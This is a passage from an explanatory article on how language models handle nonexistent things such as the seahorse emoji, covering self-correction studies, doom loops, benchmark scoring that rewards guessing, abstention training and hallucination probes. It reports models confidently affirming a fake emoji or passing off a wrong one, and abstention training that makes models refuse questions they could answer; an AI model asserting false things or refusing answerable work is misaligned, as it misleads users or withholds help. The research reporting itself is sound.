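Replies like this end in a correct denial, a false success, or a loop. Kimi K2 ended with a denial, as did Mistral Small 3.2 after printing a single unicorn emoji. Qwen2.5 7B printed a long-necked dinosaur emoji, described it as part of the fish family, and never corrected itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell into a loop. In text that reads like its working notes, it proposed the dolphin emoji more than 20 times and repeatedly rejected it. It wrote that it was repeating itself and was stuck, but continued until the text broke off.

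The same model can correct itself on one attempt and fail to on another. Tangermann reports that GPT-5 went through hundreds of emoji for one user without finding a seahorse. In heise's test, it eventually gave the right answer and suggested a combination of other emoji.

### Why the mistake shows only once it is printed

Just before the model outputs the unicorn, its final vector represents something like "seahorse emoji", but no step checks whether the chosen token matches it. On the next pass, the model reads the unicorn as if a user had typed it. Its attention can now compare "unicorn" with the earlier word "seahorse", and the mismatch makes "Wait, no" a likely continuation.

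This account is an inference from how transformers work. Researchers could test it by asking a model for a dolphin emoji and secretly replacing its correct output with a unicorn. If the model corrected the planted unicorn as readily as its own mistakes, it would be detecting the error by reading the output, without any trace of how the token was produced.

Recognising a unicorn is also easier than knowing that an emoji is missing. Mazor (2025) argues in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* that to judge something absent, people must know that they would have noticed it. Mazor's example is a shopper looking for a durian, a very strong-smelling fruit. The shopper smells nothing, sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working, and concludes that the shop has no durians. In experiments with faint images, people are slower and less confident when they judge that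 nothing is there, even when they are right.

People also catch many of their mistakes by listening to themselves. In the 1980s the psycholinguist Willem Levelt proposed that speakers monitor their own speech with the same system they use to understand other people. In a typical correction, the speaker breaks off, says a word such as "er" or "no", and then says what they meant, as in "turn left, no, right at the church". Kimi K2's corrections have the same form.

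Levelt argued that people monitor their inner speech as well as what they say aloud, because they sometimes stop after the first sound of a wrong word, before they could have heard the mistake. A model has no equivalent check between choosing a token and adding it to the text. If it reasons before answering, it can try out an emoji where the user won't see it, but gpt-oss-20b got stuck at that stage. The speaker who said "left" also had the correct word available, while a model looking for a seahorse emoji can't replace the unicorn with the correct emoji because none exists.

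Rereading helps only if the error is visible, which it isn't in an invented package name.

### Rejecting the attempt but keeping the premise

A model that recognises it has printed a unicorn can withdraw its claim that this is the seahorse emoji and still claim that a seahorse emoji exists. To give up the second claim, the model has to treat its failed attempts as evidence that the emoji doesn't exist. How strong that evidence is depends on how often the model fails to print real emoji.

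Suppose a model is 95 per cent sure that the emoji exists, and that it prints real emoji correctly nine times out of ten. If the emoji doesn't exist, the attempt is certain to fail. After one failure, the probability that the emoji exists should be

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 66 per cent

and after a second it should be 16 per cent. If the model instead assumes that it gets half of all real emoji wrong, the probability is still 83 per cent after two failures. (The calculation treats the failures as independent. If both have the same cause, the second should count for less.)

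Claude Sonnet 4's excuse in the Futurism exchange has the same effect as the second assumption. If the model cannot display emoji reliably, then producing a unicorn and a wave instead of a seahorse is only weak evidence that there is no seahorse emoji, so the model can reject both outputs and still insist that the emoji exists.

The model's opening "yes" also remains in the text and influences everything that follows. Muru Zhang and colleagues described a similar effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). When a model began with a wrong answer, such as that a prime number was not prime, it often justified it with another false statement. When asked about those false statements separately, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. The models had made these errors to fit what they had already written, even though they could recognise most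 of them.

When a model says "yes", there is a seahorse emoji, and then prints a unicorn, it notices in the same reply that the unicorn is wrong. This draws its attention to the emoji, but the error it needs to correct is the "yes". *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2024) found that models did better on five reasoning tasks when the researchers told them where their mistake was. It also found that a small classifier trained on other kinds of tasks was better at finding mistakes than a large model that was simply asked to look for them.

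### When models catch their own errors

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Jie Huang and colleagues, found that asking a model to review its reasoning without outside feedback did not reliably improve its answers and sometimes made them worse. A model that doubts every answer will abandon some correct ones. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no consensus among researchers on that question. A later benchmark, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, tested common-sense reasoning, mathematics and programming, and found that self-correction methods can improve accuracy. Those methods included outside feedback and further training as well as unaided review.

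For *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same errors into either the user's message or the model's own output, at three levels of complexity, and tested 14 open models that do not reason before answering. The models could correct errors in the user's message but often left identical ones in their own output, a "blind spot" that averaged 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. The models therefore had most of the ability they needed, but needed a cue to use it. One possible reason is that finished writing seldom contains an error followed by a correction, so pretraining provides few examples to learn from.

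In a seahorse reply, the model writes "Wait" unprompted. That is enough for it to correct the wrong emoji but often not the claim that a seahorse emoji exists, so it may still have a blind spot for the claim. To test this, researchers could show a model the sentence "There is a seahorse emoji" once in a user's message and once at the start of its own reply. If the model denied the claim much more often when it came from the user, the problem would lie partly in revising its own words, and not only in what it had learned about emoji. The researchers would also need to include true claims about other emoji, to check that the model does not simply contradict users more than itself.

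### How people reject events that never happened

People also have to reject events that never happened, which leave no memory of their own. One way is to recall a fact that rules the event out. Someone asked whether they went to a wedding last June may remember that they were in hospital all month. Psychologists call this *disqualifying monitoring*, as *Closing the door to false memory* explains. In the DRM task, a person can reject "sleep" if they remember noticing, as they heard the list, that it was missing. *Feelings of Contrast at Test Reduce False Memory in the Deese/Roediger-McDermott Paradigm* mentions another version, in which a person recalls the whole list and finds that the word isn't there.

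Another way to notice the error is to reason "I would remember that", like the man who was sure he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon. *Memory for Nonoccurrences* (Strack and Bless, 1994) proposed that people confidently reject an item if it seems memorable but they don't remember it. If it doesn't seem memorable, they can conclude little from having no memory of it, so they look for other clues. One clue in the experiments was the word "the" in a question, which presupposes that the item was there. The results supported both predictions. "The seahorse emoji" contains the same clue, and a model that cannot determine whether it should remember such an emoji may rely on the wording in the same way.

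Ghetti (2003), in *Memory for nonoccurrences*, also found that people were better at rejecting items they had not studied when those items were striking. Ghetti and Alexander (2004), in *If It Happened, I Would Remember It*, report that participants in the same experiment who were led to believe that other people had forgotten a lot accepted more of the unremarkable items but no more of the striking ones. Believing that forgetting is common thus makes a false item easier to accept, much as an unreliable display makes it easier for a model to keep affirming that the emoji exists.

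However, the four experiments in *Metacognition and Memory for Nonoccurrence* (1999) found no evidence that people use this reasoning. Participants' judgments of how striking an item was did not predict whether they rejected it, and instructions meant to change their reasoning had no effect. Mazor notes that people often can't say which items they will remember best, even when their behaviour reflects this knowledge, which could explain the first result but not the second. Mazor also describes a study in which Fritz Strack and colleagues told some participants that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and told others the opposite. Each group was more likely to call a word new if it was of the kind they had been told was easier to remember. The result suggests that people can reason this way, but perhaps not in every memory test.

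Children seem to learn which events are memorable before they learn to use that knowledge to reject false ones. Ghetti and Alexander found that five-year-olds, like adults, rated striking events as more memorable than ordinary ones. But younger children relied on this less than older children and adults did when rejecting false events. In Nelson and Narens's terms, their monitoring was more developed than their control.

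### What a model would need to do the same

A model could rule out the seahorse emoji by recalling a fact that contradicts it, such as the proposal that failed in 2018. It could also list every sea animal that has an emoji and check that the seahorse is missing. Unicode's list is finite, so this is possible, but it only works if the model's list is accurate. A model that treats the seahorse emoji as real may include it.

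To reason "I would know that", the model needs an estimate of how much it would know if the thing were real. Let p be the probability that the thing is real before the model searches its memory, r the chance that a specific fact comes to mind if the thing is real, and f the chance that a false one comes to mind if it isn't. If nothing comes to mind, the probability that the thing is real becomes

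p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In an invented example, the prior chance that an entity is real (p) is 50 per cent, and a search never finds an entity that doesn't exist (f is zero). For a common emoji, the chance that a search finds it if it is real (r) might be 98 per cent, so a search that finds nothing leaves only a 2 per cent chance that the emoji is real. For an obscure software package, r might be 20 per cent, which leaves a 44 per cent chance. When the search finds nothing, the model should therefore deny that the emoji exists but say "I don't know" about the package.

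A high f is a particular problem for models, because they readily produce plausible details. If f is 90 per cent, a model produces a detail for nine out of ten emoji that do not exist. Recalling a detail then raises the probability that the emoji is real only from 50 to 52 per cent, so searching for details is almost useless. The model would also have to recognise whether a detail belongs to this emoji or to a related one.

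A model could check that emoji display correctly by printing a dolphin and a crab before it tries the seahorse. If both came out right but the seahorse came out as a unicorn, the model would have little reason to blame the display. Researchers could test whether this check makes a model more likely to say that the seahorse emoji doesn't exist. They could also ask for real emoji before and after the missing one to see whether the model had merely become warier.

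### Loops in Gemma 4

Checking a complete list requires the model to finish it first. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* that Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes cannot. They gave four of the models eight requests for lists, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of the TV series *The Wire*. Each model answered each request 16 times, eight with reasoning and eight without, with a limit of 1,536 tokens per answer.

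Models can repeat themselves in two ways. In a *tight loop*, the model repeats the same short phrase until it runs out of tokens. In a *soft loop*, it continues a numbered list but gives the same answer for each entry. In one reply, Gemma 4 E2B named the first 47 constellations mostly correctly, then gave "Volans", a real constellation, for every entry from 48 to 88.

About 10 per cent of all replies looped, but the rate depended heavily on the request. Without reasoning, E2B looped on the constellations in seven of eight replies. Reasoning made looping more common in the largest model, 31B. Across all eight requests, it looped in 13 of 64 replies with reasoning and one of 64 without. On *The Wire*, it looped in five of eight replies with reasoning and none without.

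The researchers then looked for small changes to the models' parameters that would stop the loops. For three of the models, they looked for individual neurons, the units that make up the second step of each layer. They recorded a looping reply and scored each neuron in a promising layer:

score = −Σ a · (∂ log p / ∂a)

Here a is the neuron's activity at each token position and p is the probability of the token that continues the loop. The score estimates how much log p would change if the neuron were silenced, so a negative score marks a neuron that supports the loop. They silenced, reversed or amplified the neurons with the strongest scores and tested the edited models on complete replies. The 26B model is built from many small subnetworks called experts, each of which processes only some of the tokens, so in that model they switched off experts instead.

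The table shows how many replies looped before and after the edit. The new test used different random seeds and six other prompts, four of them rewordings of the original ones.

| Model | Edit | Original requests (of 128) | New test (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

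The evidence is strongest for E4B, where the chosen edit beat all five random edits of the same size both with and without reasoning. For 26B, the chosen edit did no better than random ones. Reversing a single neuron in E2B, the edit behind the paper's title, removed all 13 original loops but reduced loops in the new test only from six to four. The neurons with the strongest scores also differed greatly between looping replies. The edits can reduce loops, but they do not identify a "loop circuit" that the models share.

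A simpler remedy is a *repetition penalty*, which lowers the score of any token the model has already used. At a high setting, it made E4B worse at programming. Programs in the language Rust use the command "writeln!" repeatedly. Once the penalty made this command less likely, the model wrote "writable!", which does not exist.

### Doom loops

When Lazaridis and colleagues let the models write for 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two smaller ones nearly always finished. The two larger ones often fell into *doom loops*, in which they kept correcting the same item without settling on an answer. In one case, the 31B model spent thousands of tokens on the title of the sixth episode of *The Wire*. It proposed "The Detail" (the second episode), rejected it, wrote "I am looping", and started again.

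The table shows how 48 long replies to the three hardest requests ended, with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Repeating a phrase or entry | Still correcting itself | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edits reduced plain repetition, but both models finished less often than before. Most of the loops had turned into endless self-correction.

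Lazaridis and colleagues think the remaining doom loops may occur because the model lacks a fact, which no edit against repetition can supply, but they do not establish the cause. One of their results suggests that missing facts are not the whole explanation. With up to 4,000 tokens, the original 31B model listed all 88 constellations in five of eight replies, checking before it finished that none were left under W, X, Y or Z. The edited model did this in only one of eight replies and fell into doom loops in the others. The original model could recall the constellations, so the edit may have damaged the check used to decide when to stop. Similarly, an edit aimed at self-correction in the 26B model removed some late loops but caused failures on requests that had not failed before.

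The episode of *The Wire* is real and has a title, whereas the seahorse emoji does not exist. In both loops, though, the model identifies its candidate as wrong, has no better one, and does not stop. It could end the loop by writing "I don't remember the title" or "I can't find such an emoji". Both models also wrote that they were repeating themselves, so they had the information needed to stop, but they continued. Lazaridis and colleagues compare the doom loops to a failure that Duan and colleagues described in 2026, in which a reasoning model treats its own uncertain revisions as new evidence and never reaches a conclusion.

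Models can also correct themselves repeatedly when they have an answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers "answer thrashing" in its model welfare assessment. A video by Claudius Papirus, *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, describes this as the model working out one answer but being driven to write another. If that description is right, answer thrashing resembles a slip of the tongue that a speaker keeps repeating, because a correct answer is available. In the seahorse case, the only correct answer is to give up the search. The video adds that features associated with panic and frustration were active during these episodes, which does not show that the model felt anything.

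### What SeahorseBench measures

SeahorseBench is the most direct attempt to measure how models handle the seahorse question. In September 2025 it collected 60 replies from six models and had another model judge each one. The judge checked, among other things, whether the reply first said the emoji exists, insisted on this more than once, ended by denying it, or told users to find the emoji themselves. The site combined the verdicts into a "delusion score", in which higher is worse.

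The score depends heavily on how the site words its questions. The six models in one SeahorseBench release averaged 154.33, and the same models averaged 123.67 in the next release, which used reworded questions. The release numbers appear to be timestamps about 85 minutes apart, so the models are unlikely to have improved in between. Chance may explain part of the drop, because the site collected new replies, and only ten per model. An earlier release gave three models, including Kimi K2, an average of zero. Kimi K2's later replies began by affirming the emoji.

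A single score also mixes different failures. Kimi K2 said the seahorse emoji exists and printed four wrong ones but ended by correctly denying it, while Qwen2.5 7B presented a dinosaur as a seahorse with no sign of doubt. Kimi K2's reply looks more confused, but Qwen's is more likely to mislead a reader who doesn't look closely at the picture. It would be more informative to report separately how often a model first says the emoji exists, how often it recognises a wrong one, and how often it ends by denying that the emoji exists.

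The benchmark's biggest weakness is that it asks about only one emoji, which doesn't exist, so a good score may only reflect a bias toward saying no. Adding real emoji and other nonexistent ones would allow d′, a measure of how well the model tells real from nonexistent emoji, to be calculated for its first and last answers. Comparing these values would show whether self-correction improves that ability or only makes the model more inclined to say no.

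### Whether models have learned the answer from publicity

Newer models seem to do better on the seahorse question. In 2025, Kimi K2 affirmed that the emoji exists before correcting itself. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, denied that it exists in Opper's comparison, as did two other recent models. None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026.

The improvement may come from publicity, as may Gemini's correct answer in heise's test. Google's AI Mode, part of its search engine, gave Futurism an answer that described the emoji as a Mandela effect, something many people falsely remember. This shows that the system has information about this emoji, but it doesn't show that the system has become better at detecting when an emoji is missing.

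Publicity could also reinforce the error. The web now contains many copies of chatbots' confused replies to the seahorse emoji question. A model trained on them might learn that the question is usually followed by a string of wrong emoji, unless post-training or the accompanying explanations teach it otherwise.

A study of another famous informal test shows how to separate these possibilities. The programmer Simon Willison asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and people have wondered whether AI companies train their models specifically for it. Dylan Castillo investigated this by combining eight animals with six vehicles and giving each of the 48 requests to seven models three times (Willison, 2026). A model trained for Willison's test should draw the pelican on a bicycle unusually well compared with the other combinations.

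For emoji, questions about other sea animals, some that have an emoji and some that don't, would serve the same purpose. If a model denies that a seahorse emoji exists but affirms more obscure emoji that don't exist either, it has probably learned the answer to a famous question. If it answers correctly for all the animals, it has become better at judging which emoji exist.

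## Training, scoring and detection methods that reduce such errors

A model may learn from publicity that there is no seahorse emoji and still recommend a software package that doesn't exist. To reduce such errors more generally, developers can change how tests score a model, train it to abstain, monitor its internal activity as it writes, or have it look names up.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

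Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that this scoring helps hallucinations persist through post-training. If a model's best guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy however small the chance. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they tend to keep the ones that guess. Of ten influential benchmarks the researchers checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a helpful answer with factual errors.

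*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and o4-mini 20.2 per cent. GPT-5-mini's earlier score was therefore lower because it abstained, not because it had less knowledge.

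Right-or-wrong scoring can reward overconfident denials as well as inventions, because "There is no such package" is a definite answer and sometimes the right one. Suppose a model estimates a 40 per cent chance that an obscure package is invented, and its best description of the package has a 20 per cent chance of being right. Denying that the package exists then has the higher expected score, even though the package is probably real.

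### When answering is worth the risk

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore raises the expected score exactly when p is greater than t, the *confidence threshold*.

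If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, which is an error.) A model that is 60 per cent sure of its answer can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 90 per cent, it can expect 0.6 points, so it should answer. If t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses only 1 point, and the model should answer even at 60 per cent. For the obscure package, the model's confidence in both the denial and the description is below either threshold, so the best reply is now "I don't know".

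Some school exams have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, and doing so in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, because separate hallucination tests have less influence.

The 2026 paper tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. On ordinary SimpleQA questions, this cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. It helped all four models at every stated penalty. Without it, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, which is worse than answering "I don't know"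 every time.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A penalty gives a model an incentive to abstain, but it does not ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question.

Small models may respond to an explicit option to abstain but not to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With t at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

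Moon then did the monitoring for the models by telling them how likely a candidate answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. Control still failed, with the models averaging 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

Larger models do better, and the four in Kalai and colleagues' test abstained more as the threshold rose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o abstains according to its confidence even without a stated threshold. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77 per cent. Instructions may only partly override this tendency. Moon cites a finding by Kumaran and colleagues that GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions when instructed to use a threshold of only 10 per cent.

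### Results on a benchmark that penalises errors

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark of factual recall that penalises wrong answers. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it by the same amount, and refusals leave it unchanged, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. A separate hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, among the questions it did not get right.

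As of early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68 per cent). Readers can use the published figures to calculate how each model would rank under a different penalty for wrong answers, assuming it gave the same answers.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
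|---|---|---|
| Right answers | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers | about 5% | about 22% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 59 | 68 |
| Score if errors cost 1 point (net score) | 54 | 46 |
| Score if errors cost 3 points | about 45 | about 2 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one rather than declining to answer about two thirds of the time, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent, but it was not among the top three on net score, which means it got fewer than half the questions right.

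Artificial Analysis reported in April 2026 that the best accuracy on the benchmark's first version was 57 per cent and the lowest hallucination rate was 17 per cent. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, so the rise in accuracy probably understates the improvement. To measure progress on nonexistent entities, the company would need to add invented names and give models credit for rejecting them.

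### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train a model to abstain. They ask it many questions with known answers, record which ones it gets wrong, and train it to decline questions of that kind. They can also add questions about invented names, with a denial as the target reply. But the model may learn to reject names that look odd instead of using its internal signal of whether it recognizes a name.

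Another method is to reward "I don't know" more than a wrong answer but less than a right one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. If the incentive is too strong, the model can learn to always abstain, as Moon notes.

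Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to judge their own knowledge. They put each trivia question to a model in two separate conversations, once to get an answer and once to ask whether it knew the answer. They then calculated

d′type2 = z(share of "yes" when the answer was right) − z(share of "yes" when the answer was wrong)

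This is the d′ used earlier for telling real items from unreal ones, applied here to telling right answers from wrong ones.

Their training method works in rounds:

1. Make many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its parameters.
2. Give each copy one point for a right answer and one point for a "yes" or "no" that matches whether its answer was right.
3. Move the original model's parameters towards those of the copies that scored best.

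Both points are necessary because when the researchers rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question and then correctly say that it didn't know.

The method raised d′type2 in all five open models they trained. The table shows the three Qwen2.5 models, with the "yes" rates calculated from the published figures.

| Model | d′type2 | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong |
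|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.20 → 0.93 | 58% → 58% | 50% → 23% |
| 3 billion | 0.29 → 1.02 | 23% → 71% | 15% → 31% |
| 7 billion | 0.64 → 0.94 | 48% → 81% | 24% → 47% |

The smallest model claimed to know fewer of the answers it got wrong while still recognising as many of those it got right, which was the most useful improvement. The other two became better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, but also more likely to say "yes", so their false claims of knowledge doubled. A developer worried about invented packages would need to make these two models more cautious again after training. For comparison, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, although they answered far more of the questions correctly.

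Park and colleagues also tested whether the model was only responding to familiar questions. They taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then trained it to judge its knowledge using ordinary trivia. Its d′type2 on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that familiarity cannot explain the result, but the model had learned each fictional answer together with its question, so it could have recognised the questions it had seen. A stricter test would show the model all the questions but only half the answers.

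### The cost in refusals

Training a model to abstain can make it abstain on things it knows. When Park and colleagues applied R-Tuning, an earlier method that trains a model to answer only what it is estimated to know, to a small Qwen model, the share of right answers fell from 43 to 21 per cent. The model became more cautious, but its d′type2, which measures how well it judges what it knows, fell from 0.44 to −0.24. This result comes from one test on one small model, by researchers with a competing method.

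Their own method also reduces the number of correct answers. When they allowed the trained 3-billion-parameter model to reply "I don't know", the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 51 to 41 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter model's share fell by only four percentage points.

Many of the useful answers lost through such training are likely to be about rare but real things, since models in PhantomBench that often rejected invented names also tended to abstain on rare real ones. Suppose users ask about 900 obscure real packages and 100 invented ones. Training makes the model accept 20 of the invented packages instead of 60, but also makes it refuse 180 real ones that it would have described correctly. That prevents 40 errors but loses 180 useful answers. The trade is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than 4.5 times the credit for a right answer, which corresponds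 to a threshold t of about 0.82. The penalty may well be that high for code that will run on a hospital's computers, but it is not for a trivia game.

Training one model for both uses is difficult. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to adjust how often it abstained based on the threshold in the prompt, but the model did not consistently follow thresholds it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still often failed to follow the rule it had learned.

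### Detecting invented names as the model writes

Developers can monitor a model's internal activity and flag names it seems to be making up, instead of training it to reply differently. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues built probes that do this token by token (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025).

To train the probes, the researchers needed long answers in which all invented names were labelled. They had models answer thousands of prompts that invited specific details, including requests for citations and questions about court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each person, date, organisation and reference in the answers, and labelled it as supported, not supported, or lacking enough information. The researchers counted items with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

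The probe reads h, the model's vector for a token about 95 per cent of the way through its layers, and calculates

probability of hallucination = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A name's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because the error is often in a single token, such as the last digits of a wrong year. A second version of the probe also makes small trained adjustments to the model's earlier layers.

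They compared the probes with *semantic entropy*. To calculate it, a program samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each result is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct item.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adjusted layers |
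|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes did better on every test, including mathematics, which was not in their training data. They also take very little compute to run, while semantic entropy requires the model to answer repeatedly. Semantic entropy also misses the most stable false beliefs about existence, because a model that invents the same package name every time has low semantic entropy. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of comparing two answers misses them for the same reason.

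A probe trained on one model could also flag invented entities in another model's text, with scores typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the first model's own text. The probe has no access to the process that produced the name, so it must respond largely to how the text fits with what the model reading it has learned. Probes on larger models were better detectors.

The labels limit what the probes can learn. In a check on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling method caught 80.6 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged items. The method counts a lack of evidence as hallucination, so a real but obscure person may get the same label as an invented one, and the probe could learn to flag rare entities. The method also has trouble with errors that combine real entities wrongly, such as when Claude credited Karpathy with a famous paper by other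 people.

Even the better probe is not yet reliable enough to act on alone. On long factual answers, it caught 72 per cent of hallucinated items while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the others. At those rates, if a model produced 1,000 names, 50 of them invented, the probe would flag 36 invented names and 95 real ones, so nearly three quarters of its warnings would be false. Obeso and colleagues made the model stop and abstain whenever the probe's score was too high, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the model's correct answers.

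Later work suggests that a detector tuned on general questions can do poorly on obscure subjects. Moon asked models whether their own answers were correct, used questions with known answers to convert the responses into probabilities, and had a separate program abstain when the probability fell below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this worked better than letting the models decide when to abstain. But when Moon tuned the conversion on general trivia and applied it to a set that deliberately included obscure subjects, the method with a threshold of 0.75 did worse than the models' own decisions. Developers therefore need to tune a detector on the kind of names it will have to check.

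### Looking the name up

For some things, a lookup settles whether they exist. npm's registry lists every package on npm, and Unicode defines every emoji in the standard. If a program searches the current list for the correct name and finds nothing, the item isn't there, however confident the model is.

Language models often invent references, even though published papers tend to appear in many places, such as reference lists, authors' web pages and CVs. Few papers should therefore be singletons in the pretraining bound, meaning facts that appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the fault may lie in how a neural network represents such facts, and that a database of titles built from the same training data would be more reliable.

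Lookup tools help only if the model uses them. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a wrong title and a wrong year, and none searched the web. Developers can have a program check every software package name before installation instead of relying on the model's judgement. Tests that grade answers only as right or wrong still reward guessing when a search finds nothing.

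An empty web search is weaker evidence that something doesn't exist than a missing registry entry, because no search engine covers everything. The labelling method in Obeso and colleagues' study used web search, and it wrongly flagged nearly one in six correct items even though they came from Wikipedia. Items that appear on only one or two pages would probably be wrongly flagged more often. After an empty search for an obscure species or a small local company, "I couldn't find it" is a better reply than "It doesn't exist".

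Language also makes it harder to check whether an entity exists. If only local newspapers have written about a village festival, a search in English may find nothing, and a search using a different transliteration of its name can miss the pages that do exist. The model's own judgement may not make up for a failed search. Park and colleagues' training, which used English questions, raised the smallest Qwen model's d′type2 in Korean only from 0.27 to 0.42.

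Some models run offline, such as coding assistants on a laptop or inside a secure network. They can use a saved copy of a registry, but the copy goes out of date. A copy of the emoji list from 2025, for example, would lead a model to reject the pickle emoji. The saved copy should therefore include its date, so that the model can report an item as missing as of that date.

Pages that repeat an invention cause the opposite error. A search for bixonimania in early 2024 would have found blog posts and preprints, all from the team that made the disease up. Counting pages doesn't help, because ten articles that rely on one preprint amount to a single source. It is safer to trace a claim to its origin and look for a second, independent source, such as another group of doctors reporting their own patients. A package registry has a similar weakness once an attacker registers an invented name, so a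 program should also check who published the package, when, and whether it does what the model described.

Developers can combine detection with lookup by searching only for the names that a probe flags. In the example of 1,000 names, checking only the 131 flagged names would avoid 869 searches and clear most of the 95 false warnings, but it would let through the 14 invented names that the probe missed. When a registry check takes almost no effort, as with software packages, it makes more sense to check every name.

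## What these errors show about model metacognition

A registry check can stop an invented package from reaching the user even if nothing in the model registers that it made the name up. Catching an error this way is therefore no evidence of metacognition. To find out whether a model monitors its own knowledge and uses the result, researchers have to ask three questions separately:

- Does the model carry information about what it knows?
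- Does that information affect what it does?
- Can the model report the information accurately?

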